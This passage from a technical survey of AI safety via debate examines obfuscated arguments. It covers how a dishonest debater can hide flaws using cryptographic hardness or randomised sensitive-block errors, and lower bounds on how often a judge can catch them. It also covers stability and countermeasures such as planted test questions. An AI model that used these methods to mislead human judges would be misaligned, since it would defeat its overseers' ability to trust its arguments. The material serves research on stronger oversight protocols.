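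Suppose someone claims to derive a contradiction by resolution from clauses that are all true under a known assignment of truth values to the variables. A searcher can find an invalid step by working backward from the last line, which is false because it is a contradiction. A valid resolution step cannot derive a false clause from two true ones, so either the step is invalid or one of the lines it cites is false. If a cited line is false, the searcher moves to it and repeats the check. Each move leads to an earlier line, and the starting clauses are all true, so the search must end at an invalid step.

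Each move in this walk is easy, but a proof with exponentially many lines may require exponentially many moves. The walk is short if the proof is a tree with few levels. In that case, an honest side that knows such an assignment wins the debate, just as it wins a dispute about a calculation it has done itself.

No assignment makes all the starting clauses of the pigeonhole proof true, so something else must guide the walk. Li and colleagues take this guidance from the proofs of the theorems that rule out such short proofs. They begin with theorems about width, the number of terms in a proof's longest clause. For a version of the pigeonhole principle with short starting clauses, they show that finding an error in a purported proof narrower than the theorem allows is PLS-complete, meaning that the problem is in PLS and every problem in PLS reduces to it.

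For proofs with too few lines, the search also uses random choices. Fixing some variables at random is likely to remove the wide clauses from a short proof, and a local search can then find an error in the remaining narrow proof. Li and colleagues define a class that combines PLS with a weak pigeonhole principle, which guarantees that most random choices are good. They show that Haken's theorem gives a complete problem for this class.

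The most general result applies to every true lower bound on the length of resolution proofs. Finding the error in a purported proof shorter than the bound allows is at least as hard as the problems in this class, whatever statement the proof claims to establish. This is a worst-case result, so the errors in some short proofs can encode the solution to a hard local search problem, but most may not. The result also applies only to solvers that look up individual lines of a proof too long to read in full.

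Refuter problems also arise for programs. A single-tape Turing machine needs time proportional to *n*² to recognise palindromes of length *n*, so a much faster machine must give a wrong answer for some word. Li and colleagues recount a result by Lijie Chen, Jiatu Li and Igor Oliveira that this theorem is logically equivalent to a weak form of the pigeonhole principle. This suggests that finding such a word is closely related to finding a collision.

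### When a proof that a flaw exists also finds it

The honest side's reason for believing that a flaw exists can sometimes be turned into a method for finding it. In 1985, Samuel Buss proved a theorem of this kind for S¹₂, a theory of arithmetic whose reasoning corresponds roughly to polynomial-time computation. If S¹₂ proves that every instance of a search problem has a solution, then some polynomial-time algorithm finds one. Buss and Krajíček later showed that for a slightly stronger theory, T¹₂, the search problem is in PLS (polynomial local search).

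By Fermat's little theorem, if *a* is between 1 and N − 1, and *a*^(N−1) does not leave a remainder of 1 on division by N, then N has a divisor other than 1 and itself. If S¹₂ could prove this, Buss's theorem would give a fast way to turn a failed Fermat test into a divisor. A debater could start from the remainder 2274 for 8051 and calculate 83 or 97, and could factor large RSA numbers in the same way. So if factoring is hard, every proof of Fermat's little theorem must use reasoning that goes beyond S¹₂. The usual proof multiplies together all the numbers below N, which would take exponential time to carry out.

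Fleming and colleagues describe the same obstacle for the AKS test, a 2002 method that decides in polynomial time, without random choices, whether a number is prime. A proof in S¹₂ that the test is always correct would give a polynomial-time algorithm for factoring. They know of no other published polynomial-time algorithm whose proof of correctness lies outside S¹₂.

An honest side that can prove a flaw exists should check whether the proof can be carried out in S¹₂. If so, the side can extract a fast search for the flaw from the proof. The flaw can stay hidden only if every proof that it exists uses stronger principles, such as the pigeonhole principle for exponentially large sets.

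### Assumptions that give hard instances

Any of several standard cryptographic assumptions implies that some problems in TFNP are hard on average, so a dishonest side can generate instances that efficient solvers nearly always fail to solve.

One-way permutations, if they exist, give hard instances of this search problem. They are one-way functions that match each *n*-bit input with a different *n*-bit output. The dishonest side can draw an output at random and claim that no input produces it. Collision-resistant hash functions and the assumed hardness of factoring or discrete logarithms also give hard instances.

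One-way functions in general are not known to be enough, without a further assumption, to build a hard total search problem, meaning one in which every instance has a solution. Someone who picks an input and publishes the function's output knows that a solution exists. But other strings of the same length may have none, and a checker may be unable to tell the two kinds apart. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (Pass and Venkitasubramaniam, 2020) distinguishes two natural ways to generate problems that are guaranteed to have solutions. The person setting the problem can generate it together with its solution, which is possible for hard problems exactly when one-way functions exist. Or they can use a total search problem, which puts the problem in the class TFNP. In a debate, the first method gives a flaw that the debater planted and can locate, while the second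 lets the debater set up a flaw that nobody has located.

### Starting from problems that may have no solution

Hubáček and colleagues start from a much weaker assumption, that some problem in NP is hard on average, which doesn't require one-way functions. A typical hard problem in NP has many instances with no solution, and nobody can tell which they are. The researchers get around this by bundling instances together so that at least one has a solution.

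Suppose a generator turns 1,000 random bits into an instance, and half of all possible bit strings give an instance with a solution. We choose 1,100 random strings, each of 1,000 bits, to serve as shifts. Given a string *r*, we flip its bits wherever the first shift has a 1 and run the generator on the result. Repeating this with the other shifts gives 1,100 instances in total, and the new task is to solve any one of them.

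For a given *r*, the chance that none of the instances has a solution is 1/2¹¹⁰⁰. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings *r*, so the chance that this happens for at least one of them is at most 1/2¹⁰⁰. Almost every choice of shifts therefore guarantees that, for every *r*, at least one instance has a solution.

The new task is still hard. Someone who could solve it efficiently could attack an instance of the original problem by choosing *r* so that the instance appeared at a random place in the bundle. The solver would pick that place about once in 1,100 successes, which is often enough to contradict the assumption that the original problem is hard. This argument requires a generator whose random bits are public, and Hubáček and colleagues show how to obtain one from a generator that keeps them secret.

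The theorem needs a suitable fixed set of shifts for each problem size. One option is to include these sets in the problem's definition, which gives a non-uniform version of TFNP. The other is to assume that some problem solvable in exponential time needs exponentially large circuits, even if the circuits are given answers to questions from a class above NP. An algorithm can then find suitable shifts without randomness.

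A debate could avoid this condition by taking the shifts from a public random source. The honest side would then have at most a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being wrong when it claims that a solution exists. The flaw would still be hard to locate, because Hubáček and colleagues' hardness argument works even when the solver knows the shifts.

The bundled problem may have an enormous number of solutions. Alon Rosen, Gil Segev and Ido Shahaf showed that this is unavoidable for methods that use a one-way function only as a black box. Hubáček and colleagues get around this by also assuming one-to-one one-way functions and a kind of proof that hides which solution the prover knows. Under the same condition about the shifts, they construct a hard problem in which each instance has at most two solutions. Such a problem would give a dishonest side an argument with one or two flaws.

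Pass and Venkitasubramaniam remove the extra assumption but reach a less specific conclusion. They prove that if some problem in NP is hard on average, then either one-way functions exist or TFNP contains a problem that is hard on average. Their proof treats the hard problem as a game, in which a challenger sends many random instances and a solver must solve at least a third of them. A solver with unlimited computing power nearly always wins, and they add a round to the game so that such a solver can always win. They then show that, if one-way functions don't exist, the added round can be removed without making the game easy, which leaves a problem in TFNP.

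This result assumes a problem that is hard at every sufficiently large size, but the problem it produces might be hard only at infinitely many sizes. Apart from this small gap, average-case hardness in NP is enough for a dishonest side to generate false claims whose flaws certainly exist and are hard to find. If the hardness takes the form of one-way functions, though, the dishonest side may have to plant the flaw and convince the honest side that it is there.

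Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026) note in *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* that nobody knows whether one-way functions alone make any of the standard subclasses of TFNP hard, even in the worst case. They prove that PPAD is hard on average in an idealised setting where everyone can look up values of the same random function. In this setting, any solver that makes polynomially many lookups has a negligible chance of finding a solution. It is an open problem whether a real hash function or another well-studied cryptographic assumption could replace the random function.

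### If P = NP

If P = NP, every problem in TFNP has a polynomial-time algorithm, and all these ways of hiding a flaw fail. For 8051, the honest side would first ask whether the number has a divisor from 2 to 45. This question is in NP, because a divisor in that range would prove a "yes" answer. The honest side could then answer it quickly, challenge the half containing the flaw, and do the same at every later choice.

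The same method works for exponents, preimages, collisions and Wrong Proof. At each step, the honest side asks whether the part of the argument it is considering contains an error. If P = NP, one-way functions can't exist, so it makes no difference whether the dishonest side planted the error.

A proof that P = NP might not help a debater much in practice, because the algorithms could be as slow as the hypothetical factoring method that takes *n*¹⁰ steps.

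Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP would make flaws hard to locate. Harry Buhrman and colleagues constructed an artificial setting in which every algorithm can consult a special oracle, P and NP differ, and all total search problems (the class TFNP) are still easy. Any proof that P ≠ NP makes TFNP hard would have to use methods that fail in this setting.

The questions the honest side asks are in NP only because it can check a leaf without help. If a leaf depends on a human's opinion that no program can predict, the honest side could not compute which branch to choose even if P = NP.

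## Hiding a flaw without cryptography

If the leaves of an argument depend on human judgement, the dishonest side may be able to hide a flaw without relying on an unproven assumption about factoring, discrete logarithms or hashes. When the honest side can only learn what a person would say about a leaf by asking them, it has to search for the flaw by asking questions, and theorists can prove how many it needs.

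*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who asks an AI system to review the existing studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and to leave out any with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter of judgement. Suppose the system claims that all 1,000 studies in its review pass this test, and the honest side knows from an audit that exactly one fails, but not which one. If the honest side can't predict the judgements, it can only submit studies to the judge one at a time, and after *m* judgements its chance of having found the bad study is *m*/1,000.

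Theorists model this kind of judgement as an oracle, a device that answers any question in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. Judgement modelled this way is called black-box judgement.

### Questions that neither debater can answer

The model in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* has two oracles. One gives a human's judgements, and the other gives whatever the debaters can work out with their own heuristics. Either can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Whenever the human oracle answers "yes" or "no", the debaters' oracle gives the same answer, but it can also answer some questions that the human oracle can't. The post assumes that a program can replace any question to the debaters' oracle with a longer series of steps that a human can judge.

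Suppose an argument relies on 1,000 answers from the debaters' oracle, and checking each answer takes 1,000 steps that a human can judge. Writing out the whole argument would take a million steps. In a two-stage debate, one debater lists its 1,000 answers and the opponent challenges one of them. The first debater then writes out the 1,000 steps behind that answer, the opponent challenges one step, and the judge rules on it. The debaters have written only about 2,000 steps. Each additional stage multiplies the length of the full argument by 1,000 but adds only 1,000 steps to the debate.

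This saving depends on the opponent knowing which answer to challenge. A dishonest side can choose 1,000 questions to which the debaters' oracle replies "I don't know", and answer each one "yes" or "no" anyway. In the worst case, exactly one of these answers is wrong. The honest side gets "I don't know" from the same oracle every time, so it has to check all 1,000 answers, which again takes a million steps.

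The post uses the primality argument to show that a dishonest side can sometimes do this efficiently. But the model depends on a single wrong answer being enough to make the conclusion false, not on factoring or any particular reason why the debaters can't answer.

### Measuring how easily wrong answers can hide

In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity to measure how easily an argument can hide wrong answers. The quantity comes from query complexity, the study of how much of its input an algorithm has to read.

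Suppose a debater answers "yes" or "no" to each of *q* subclaims, and an agreed rule turns these answers into a verdict on the main claim. A set of answers is a sensitive block if reversing all of them would change the verdict. If the verdict is wrong, the debater's wrong answers form a sensitive block, because correcting them would give the right verdict.

A dishonest debater could choose a sensitive block at random and get exactly those answers wrong. To hide them well, it would choose each block's probability to minimize the highest chance that any single answer is wrong. If that minimum is 1/ρ, the argument's fractional block sensitivity is ρ. When ρ is high, the wrong answers are hard to find.

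Li and colleagues define the same number by a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to maximise and the limits on it are weighted sums. It gives each sensitive block *B* a weight *w*_*B* and asks for the largest possible total:

- Maximise the sum of *w*_*B* over all sensitive blocks *B*.
- Every *w*_*B* must be at least 0.
- For each subclaim *i*, the weights of the blocks that contain *i* must add up to at most 1.

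Dividing the weights by their total ρ turns them into probabilities, and each subclaim is then in the chosen block with probability at most 1/ρ.

For example, suppose a claim counts as true if most of three papers support it, and the debater says that all three do. The verdict changes only if at least two of these answers are wrong, so the smallest sensitive blocks are the three possible pairs. Each paper is in two pairs, so each pair can have weight 1/2, for a total of 3/2. The dishonest side picks a pair at random, so each answer is wrong with probability 2/3.

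If every weight had to be 0 or 1, the largest total would be the maximum number of sensitive blocks that don't overlap. Any two pairs of papers overlap, so that number is 1 here. *All Classical Adversary Methods are Equivalent for Total Functions* (2017) proves that, with *n* subclaims, the fractional value is at most the square root of *n* times the whole-number value. In this example, that limit is √3, or about 1.73.

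The same calculation works for longer arguments, including Li and colleagues' two claims about 99 papers:

| What the debater claims | Fewest wrong answers that overturn it | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| All *q* subclaims hold | 1 of *q* | *q* |
| 66 of 99 papers support the claim, and 50 are needed | 17 of 66 | 66/17, about 3.9 |
| 50 of 99 papers support the claim, and 50 are needed | 1 of 50 | 50 |

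In the first case, every subclaim is a sensitive block by itself and can have a weight of 1, so the total is *q*. In the second, the blocks that matter are the sets of 17 supposed supporters, and spreading the weight evenly over them gives 66/17. For a large number of papers with two thirds in favour, at least a sixth of all the answers must be wrong for the majority to be false, so the value approaches (2/3)/(1/6) = 4. In the third case, each of the 50 supposed supporters is a sensitive block by itself, so the total is 50. The second and third arguments use the same 99 papers and the same majority rule, but wrong answers are about thirteen times as easy to hide in the third.

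### Choosing what to check

The opponent has to choose one subclaim to check without knowing which answers are wrong. Its best guaranteed chance of picking a wrong one is also 1/ρ. This follows from the duality theorem for linear programs, which pairs each maximisation with a minimisation that has the same optimal value. Here the minimisation assigns each subclaim *i* a weight *t*_*i* so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1 and the total weight is as small as possible. Dividing each weight by the total gives the probability with which the opponent should check that subclaim.

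These probabilities can be unequal. Suppose a claim is true if a certain dataset is genuine and most of three papers support it, and the debater says the dataset is genuine and all three papers support the claim. The dataset gets a weight of 1 and each paper gets ½, for a total of 5/2. The opponent should therefore check the dataset with probability 2/5 and each paper with probability 1/5. If the dataset is fake, the opponent finds out with probability 2/5, and if two papers don't support the claim, it finds one of them with the same probability. Checking all four equally often would catch a fake dataset only a quarter of the time.

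To calculate these probabilities, the opponent needs to know the rule and the debater's answers, but not whether any answer is right.

### How many questions a checker needs

In a tree with *d* levels of splitting, these values multiply. Li and colleagues prove that if the fractional block sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, a checker that errs with probability at most ε has to ask the oracle at least

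(1 − 2ε)ρ^*d*

questions. The checker in this theorem stands for the judge and an honest opponent working together. It sees the whole tree, can choose each question in light of earlier answers, and can talk to the other debater as much as it likes. The theorem puts no limit on its computing power.

A conjunctive tree with ten subclaims at each of three levels has ρ = 10 and 1,000 leaves. A checker that is wrong at most 1 per cent of the time must ask at least 980 questions, so it can do little better than ask about every leaf.

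Suppose a tree of the same shape uses a more forgiving rule, under which a claim is true if at least seven of its ten subclaims are. Suppose also that every true claim has eight true subclaims and every false one has six. Overturning a true claim then takes two errors among its eight true subclaims, and overturning a false one takes one error among its four false subclaims, so the value is 4 at every split. This makes ρ^*d* 64, so the theorem requires only 63 questions.

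To prove this for the conjunctive tree, suppose that all 1,000 leaves are true and the checker asks at most *m* questions. Its chances of asking about each leaf add up to at most *m*, so there is a leaf that it asks about with probability at most *m*/1,000. If that leaf alone is changed to false, the main claim becomes false, but the checker gets the same answers unless it asks about that leaf. Its chance of accepting the claim therefore changes by at most *m*/1,000. That chance must fall from at least 1 − ε to at most ε, so *m*/1,000 is at least 1 − 2ε.

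In other trees, changing one leaf may not overturn the claim, so the proof changes a set of leaves. At the top of the tree, it draws a sensitive block of subclaims with the probabilities from the linear program. Each subclaim is in the block with probability at most 1/ρ, so the branches below the block receive, on average, at most a fraction 1/ρ of the checker's expected questions. At least one block therefore receives no more than that fraction, and the proof repeats the step inside each of its branches. After *d* levels, this gives a set of leaves that together receive at most a fraction 1/ρ^*d* of the expected questions, and reversing them all changes the verdict on the main claim. Li and colleagues note that earlier work by Justin Gilmer, Michael Saks and Srikanth Srinivasan on combining functions leads to the same ρ^*d* scale.

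Knowing that the main claim is false doesn't help a checker find a flaw much faster. If the dishonest side chooses a sensitive block of leaves at random, using the weights for the whole tree, each leaf is wrong with probability at most 1/ρ^*d*. Until the checker hits a wrong leaf, it gets the same answers as it would if the claim were true, so they don't help it decide where to look. Its chance of finding a wrong leaf in *m* questions is therefore at most *m*/ρ^*d*.

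### The matching upper bound

An opponent that uses the best checking probabilities at every level needs roughly this many questions. If the main claim is false, the opponent has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of moving to another false answer, so it reaches a wrong leaf with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*. Repeating the debate about ρ^*d* times gives it a good chance of exposing the lie. With about ρ^*d* log *n* repetitions, where *n* is the length of the question, the chance of missing the lie every time becomes very small. Li and colleagues use this in a protocol to counter obfuscated arguments. A debater loses if its answers are too sensitive, and otherwise its opponent picks a subclaim using the best checking probabilities.

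In the example with ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, each debate ends with one question to the judge and exposes a false claim with probability at least 1/64. After 293 debates, the chance that all of them missed the false claim is below 1 per cent. Those 293 questions are more than the 63 in the lower bound, but far fewer than the 1,000 leaves. In the conjunctive tree, the same confidence would take 4,603 debates, so checking every leaf would be quicker.

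Judging a debate takes much less effort if the honest side already knows which answers are wrong. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studies debates between all-powerful debaters and counts how many bits the judge has to read. A conjunctive argument that combines 1,000 leaves two at a time has 999 steps. One debater writes down the result of every step, and the other points to one that is wrong. The judge reads ten bits to identify the step, one for its result and two for its inputs, 13 in all. An honest side that can learn the answers only by asking may need close to 1,000 questions to find out where to point.

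### Assumptions behind the lower bound

Li and colleagues' theorem requires every leaf to contain a different question. If all the leaves of a conjunctive tree contained the same question, answering it once would settle the main claim, however many leaves there were.

The answers also have to be independent, meaning that any combination of them is possible. Suppose 1,000 leaves state that a beam can carry 1 kilogram, 2 kilograms and so on up to 1,000. A beam that can carry 1,000 kilograms can carry any smaller load, so a checker has to ask only about the last leaf. Many human judgements are linked more loosely. For example, someone who finds a serious flaw in one study has reason to look harder at others by the same team.

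The theorem also assumes that the checker can learn about judgements only by asking. The primality tree is conjunctive too, so a checker that could only ask whether a given number divides RSA-2048 would have to ask about nearly every candidate up to the square root. The number field sieve isn't limited to such questions. It computes with RSA-2048 directly and needs vastly fewer steps.

Learning to predict human judgements does not by itself exempt a debater from the bound, because each prediction counts as a question in the theorem. Doubly-efficient debate doesn't help, because it reduces only the human's share of the work. A debater could do better only if it could assess many leaves at once, which would require some knowledge of how the answers are related.

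Looking inside the black box can help. In the classic result IP = PSPACE, a weak checker can verify very hard computations by exploiting how they are written down. Li and colleagues think it implausible that this could work for human judgement, since it would require something like reading the code that produces that judgement. They mention a protocol by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi for answers that follow a simple algebraic pattern, a case their lower bound does not cover. They conclude that debate protocols can improve on ρ^*d* only by relaxing the black-box assumption, which all earlier theoretical work on debate had made.

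So the dishonest side can hide a flaw without cryptography, but only if nobody can work out the leaves' answers from one another. The theorem shows that the search is long if human judgement is a black box, but it does not establish how closely real judgements fit that description.

### Stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues arrived at the same measure while designing prover-estimator debate as a remedy for obfuscated arguments. In this protocol, one debater splits a claim into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. A dishonest estimator could make a true claim look false by spreading small errors across many estimates. To prevent this, the honest debater's argument has to be ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim's estimated probability is within ε of the truth, the resulting probability for the main claim is within ρε of the truth.

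An argument is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity, measured at the correct answers, is at most ρ. The estimator's forecast assigns a probability to every possible set of wrong answers. Its error on subclaim *i* is the total probability of the sets containing *i*, and its error on the main claim is the total probability of the sensitive blocks. If the error on each subclaim can be at most ε, we can find the largest possible error on the main claim by solving the earlier linear program with every weight multiplied by ε.

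This definition comes from the July 2026 revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which corrected an error in the main theorem of the first preprint. The earlier definition limited the estimator's error on each subclaim given the answers to the subclaims before it. The new one limits the overall error on each subclaim and allows the errors to be correlated.

In the example of three supportive papers, suppose an estimator assigns each paper an independent 10 per cent chance of being unsupportive. The chance that at least two are unsupportive, which would make the estimator wrong about the majority, is 2.8 per cent. A second estimator assigns a 15 per cent chance to a random pair of the papers being unsupportive, and otherwise treats all three as supportive. It also gives each paper a 10 per cent chance of being unsupportive, but it is wrong about the majority 15 per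 cent of the time. This is 3/2 times its error on each paper, as the fractional block sensitivity of 3/2 predicts.

The old definition would have excluded the second estimator, because after that estimator labels the first paper unsupportive, it gives the second a 50 per cent chance of being unsupportive too. Under that definition, the argument's stability value at this error level would be only 0.28.

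The first preprint's theorem required a fractional block sensitivity of ½, so that errors would shrink on the way up the tree. Under the corrected definition, errors don't shrink in the worst case, because if reversing some set of answers changes the verdict, giving that set a weight of 1 makes the fractional block sensitivity at least 1. The revised guarantee therefore gets weaker as the tree gets deeper. Training needs on the order of ρ^*d* debates before it gives a useful signal, compared with *q*^*d* if the opponent picks subclaims at random.

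The first preprint also suggested making arguments stable by taking a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence for each claim, but acknowledged that the protocol couldn't check whether the evidence was independent. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum post, works out that if a shared blind spot makes every piece wrong together 10 per cent of the time, the vote is also wrong 10 per cent of the time, however many pieces there are. Fractional block sensitivity allows for such correlations. For a majority vote in which every piece of evidence is supportive, its value is always below 2, so if each piece has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong less than 20 per cent of the time. Adding more evidence does not improve this worst case.

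Brown-Cohen and colleagues require stability only to ensure that an honest debater with a correct argument can win. An honest estimator can do as well on average as a dishonest opponent even if the opponent's argument is unstable. But an honest debater can lose if its only argument is a long conjunctive one, even if every step is true and both debaters know it.

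## Why "there is a flaw somewhere" may not persuade the judge

An honest debater may be certain that its opponent's argument contains a flaw without being able to locate it. Saying so helps only if the judge can check the debater's reason for being certain. Some reasons take a minute to check, while others rest on long arguments or on experience that the judge doesn't share.

### Ways of knowing that a flaw exists

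One way to show that an argument contains an error is to prove the opposite conclusion. A quick test shows that RSA-2048 is composite, so any argument that it is prime contains an error. Similarly, there are more 257-bit messages than SHA-256 outputs, so at least two of these messages must collide, and any argument that none do contains an error. Neither proof depends on the steps of the opposing argument, so neither shows where the error is.

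A counterexample works in the same way. Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that, for positive whole numbers, a fifth power is never the sum of two, three or four smaller fifth powers. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224, so every supposed proof of the conjecture, however long, contains an error. A counterexample can also help locate the error. If the proof is a chain of statements about arbitrary numbers, the honest side can substitute these five numbers and look for the first false statement. This works only if the honest side can evaluate the statements and the chain is short enough to search.

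The honest side may also know from experience with similar arguments that there is a flaw. A journal editor who has received fifty short proofs of a famous conjecture, all wrong, can be nearly sure that the next one is wrong before reading it. This evidence is weaker than a proof of a flaw, because the next submission could be correct. It is also harder to pass on, because a judge who has not seen the other fifty has to take the editor's word for them.

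### The paradox of the preface

People can have this kind of evidence against their own work. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in a new book, but also believes that at least one of them is false, because readers and reviewers found mistakes in the author's earlier books. Makinson quotes a mathematician who thanks his colleagues in a preface and adds that the book's errors are not their fault. Makinson takes such admissions to be sincere.

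The author's beliefs can't all be true, because if every statement in the book is true, the preface is false. But each belief seems reasonable, and giving up any one of them would seem arbitrary.

Makinson tentatively answers that a person can have good reason for each belief in a set without the whole set being rational. He takes the example to show only that each of the author's beliefs is rational. He admits that the author would then have to change some beliefs to have a rational set, which may be unwelcome.

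The conflict disappears if the author uses probabilities. If the book contains 1,000 independent statements, the author can consistently be 99.5 per cent sure of each one and 99.3 per cent sure that the book contains a mistake.

Like the preface's author, an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can think each step is probably right and be sure that some step is wrong, without being confused. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument. The author's reason for expecting mistakes comes from other books, so it would be just as good if this book had none. The test on RSA-2048 is better evidence because its result depends on the number in dispute, and a prime would have passed.

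### The symmetry argument

Barnes and Christiano argue that a judge may be unable to tell an obfuscated argument from an honest one. Their reasoning has four premises:

- The honest side's argument can also be a long tree in which a few errors, or even one, would be fatal.
- The dishonest side can say that this tree contains an error that nobody can locate.
- Any step the judge checks is correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.
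- The judge has no other evidence about which argument contains an error.

If all four hold, the judge sees the same thing in both cases. One debater presents a complicated argument and says the chance of an error is low enough to trust it, and the other says the chance is too high. The only way left to tell the cases apart is to check enough steps to find an error if there is one.

Checking a sample of the steps hardly helps. Suppose a judge thinks an argument with a million leaves is equally likely to be sound or to contain exactly one false leaf. If the judge checks 1,000 leaves at random and finds them all correct, the probability that the argument is sound rises only from 50 to 50.025 per cent. To become 99 per cent sure that it is sound, the judge would have to check about 990,000 leaves.

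Barnes and Christiano's physics debates support the premise that honest arguments can be long. They drew parts of two honest argument trees to compare with the dishonest ones, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree filled in. At the leaves, the two sides disagreed by at most a few percentage points, with one side giving a claim nearly 100 per cent and the other 96. The judge often needed to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

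The same trees suggest that honest arguments hold up less well than the premise about checked steps implies. In an honest argument about three icebergs, one claim was so poorly supported that the honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on it. The debater would have had to go back and rebuild that part around the forces on the iceberg. If honest arguments contain steps that a judge would reject, they are even harder to tell apart from dishonest ones.

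For the last premise, Barnes and Christiano look for features that might distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones. One is a mismatch between the argument and the debater's real reasons for its belief. But an honest debater's argument may not match its reasoning either, because if it reached its conclusion through shortcuts, it has to justify them to the judge or argue without them. Length and fragility don't identify dishonest arguments either, since honest ones can have both.

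Barnes and Christiano give three reasons why the honest side may also be unable to use its opponent's silence as evidence. The opponent might not have found an error even if there was one, the honest side might not know whether the opponent would have found it, or the honest side might know but be unable to explain why to the judge.

### Testing the premises on RSA-2048

In Barnes and Christiano's example, the honest side supports its primality test with two claims: that a certain lemma is true, and that the lemma makes the test right whenever it reports that a number is composite. The dishonest side gives its two claims about factors below and above X. Each side can then say that the other has made a mistake, but that it can't locate the mistake.

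The honest argument is short here, contrary to the premise that it is long. If the honest side uses Fermat's test, the lemma is Fermat's little theorem, whose proof takes about four steps. All that remains is to run the test, which the judge can do on any computer. A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's report asked why the judge couldn't verify all of the honest side's argument. For this number the judge can, though the dishonest side's argument is far too long to verify in full.

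The dishonest side can still say that the honest proof contains an error nobody can locate. In a 2021 interview with Filan on the podcast AXRP, Barnes imagines a debater who says it can't find the mistake because the proof is too long. She replies that this proof is not very long, and that finding a mistake in it would clearly be much easier than finding the factors. The judge can ask the debater which of the four steps it rejects, or check all of them.

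The premise about checked steps fails for the same reason. A judge who can check every step of the honest argument doesn't have to rely on a sample.

A judge who couldn't follow the proof could still learn something from the dishonest side's failure to name a mistake in it. Suppose the dishonest side would find a mistake in a proof this short 95 per cent of the time if there were one. Its failure to name one then makes the judge's odds that the proof is sound 20 times higher, which takes a judge who started at even odds to a probability of about 95 per cent. The honest side's failure to name a false leaf in the primality tree is almost no evidence that the tree is sound, because a debater that can't factor RSA-2048 would fail whether or not the tree had a false leaf.

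To reason this way, the judge has to learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof, though it is enough to know that these debaters can't factor this number. The honest side can point out that RSA Security once offered $200,000 for the factors of RSA-2048 and that nobody claimed the prize.

Barnes and Christiano largely agree with this criticism. They don't believe the example would be a problem for debate, because the two arguments look very different. The honest side might convince the judge that the failure to find a mistake is evidence for its own proof but not for its opponent's. The rules could also ban the kind of argument the dishonest side makes. Barnes and Christiano are concerned about cases where the two arguments look more alike. They also point out that mathematicians have sometimes accepted incorrect proofs for years.

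### Knowledge without a short proof

Barnes and Christiano take the problem seriously because they think much expert knowledge has no counterpart to the short proof about RSA-2048. In their view, experts are often justified in being 90 per cent confident of an answer even though they couldn't, in a reasonable time, write an argument that would justify the same confidence in a layperson who checked every step. Experts use concepts that make their reasoning compact, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience, without being able to derive them from anything simpler.

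A trained model could be in the same position. To defend its answer, it needs an argument that the judge can follow. Every such argument might be so long and awkward that the model couldn't find an error in it. The opponent couldn't be expected to find one either, so its failure to point one out would be only weak evidence that the argument is sound. Alternatively, the argument might match the model's concepts closely enough for an error to stand out, but the model can't convince the judge of this. In that case, the opponent's failure to point out an error is good evidence that the argument is sound, but the judge has no reason to treat it as good evidence.

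One commenter suggested that the honest side should start a second debate about whether its opponent's argument is of the suspicious kind. According to the reply, this is the obvious next step but probably won't always work. An expert may feel that one approach to a physics problem will be messier than another, based only on the experience of solving many problems. In the AXRP interview, Barnes describes two debaters who disagree about whether to solve a problem using conservation of energy or by adding up forces. Each says that its own approach has worked better in the past, and the judge can't settle this without going through the past problems.

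The judge's knowledge of the subject matters too. Barnes said that an odd argument about mechanics might look fishy to her, because arguments from energy are generally simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. An obfuscated argument can therefore succeed even when an expert knows it is wrong, as long as the expert can't explain the flaw to the judge.

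Barnes concluded that debate would need an additional method for this kind of knowledge. She described one called imitative generalisation, in which a model goes through its training data once and produces something people can query about what the data showed. Debaters could then refer to it instead of searching the data again in each dispute.

Barnes and Christiano's reply is convincing about some kinds of knowledge, but it doesn't show how common they are. An expert who relies on intuition may still have a short argument, or several independent pieces of evidence a judge could check. The factoring example can't settle this because the honest side has an unusually good proof in that case.

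### Testing the opponent with a planted question

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes a way for the honest side to use its opponent's ignorance. A dishonest side that says no number in some interval divides RSA-2048 is claiming to know something it doesn't. The honest side can test this claim by asking a similar question that it has built around an answer it already knows.

For factoring, the test has four steps:

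1. The honest side picks two primes at random and multiplies them.
2. It gives the product to a fresh copy of its opponent, which has not seen the debate.
3. It asks the copy whether the product has a factor in a certain interval.
4. If the copy gives an answer, the honest side may continue the debate on this new question. If the copy says that it doesn't know, the honest side has to go back to the original argument and choose a branch.

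In the small example with N = 8051, the honest side might multiply 79 by 103 to get 8137, then ask a fresh copy whether any number from 46 to 90 divides 8137. The dishonest side has to answer "no" to every such question about 8051. If the copy can't tell the two numbers apart, it will answer "no" about 8137 too. The honest side knows that 79 is a factor, so it can challenge the half containing 79 at every split until the judge divides 8137 by 79. The copy could find the factor itself with numbers this small, but not with 2,048-bit products.

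The test works only if the honest side can produce a question together with its answer, and if the opponent can't distinguish that question from those in real debates. Products of two random primes meet the first condition. They meet the second if the honest side picks its primes the same way as whoever made the original number. If its primes were too small or too close together, for example, the copy might notice and say that it doesn't know.

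The Fermat number F20 would be a harder case. Mathematicians know that it is composite, but it is a single number with a special form, so the copy could immediately distinguish a question about a product of two random primes from one about F20.

### When the honest side can't plant an answer

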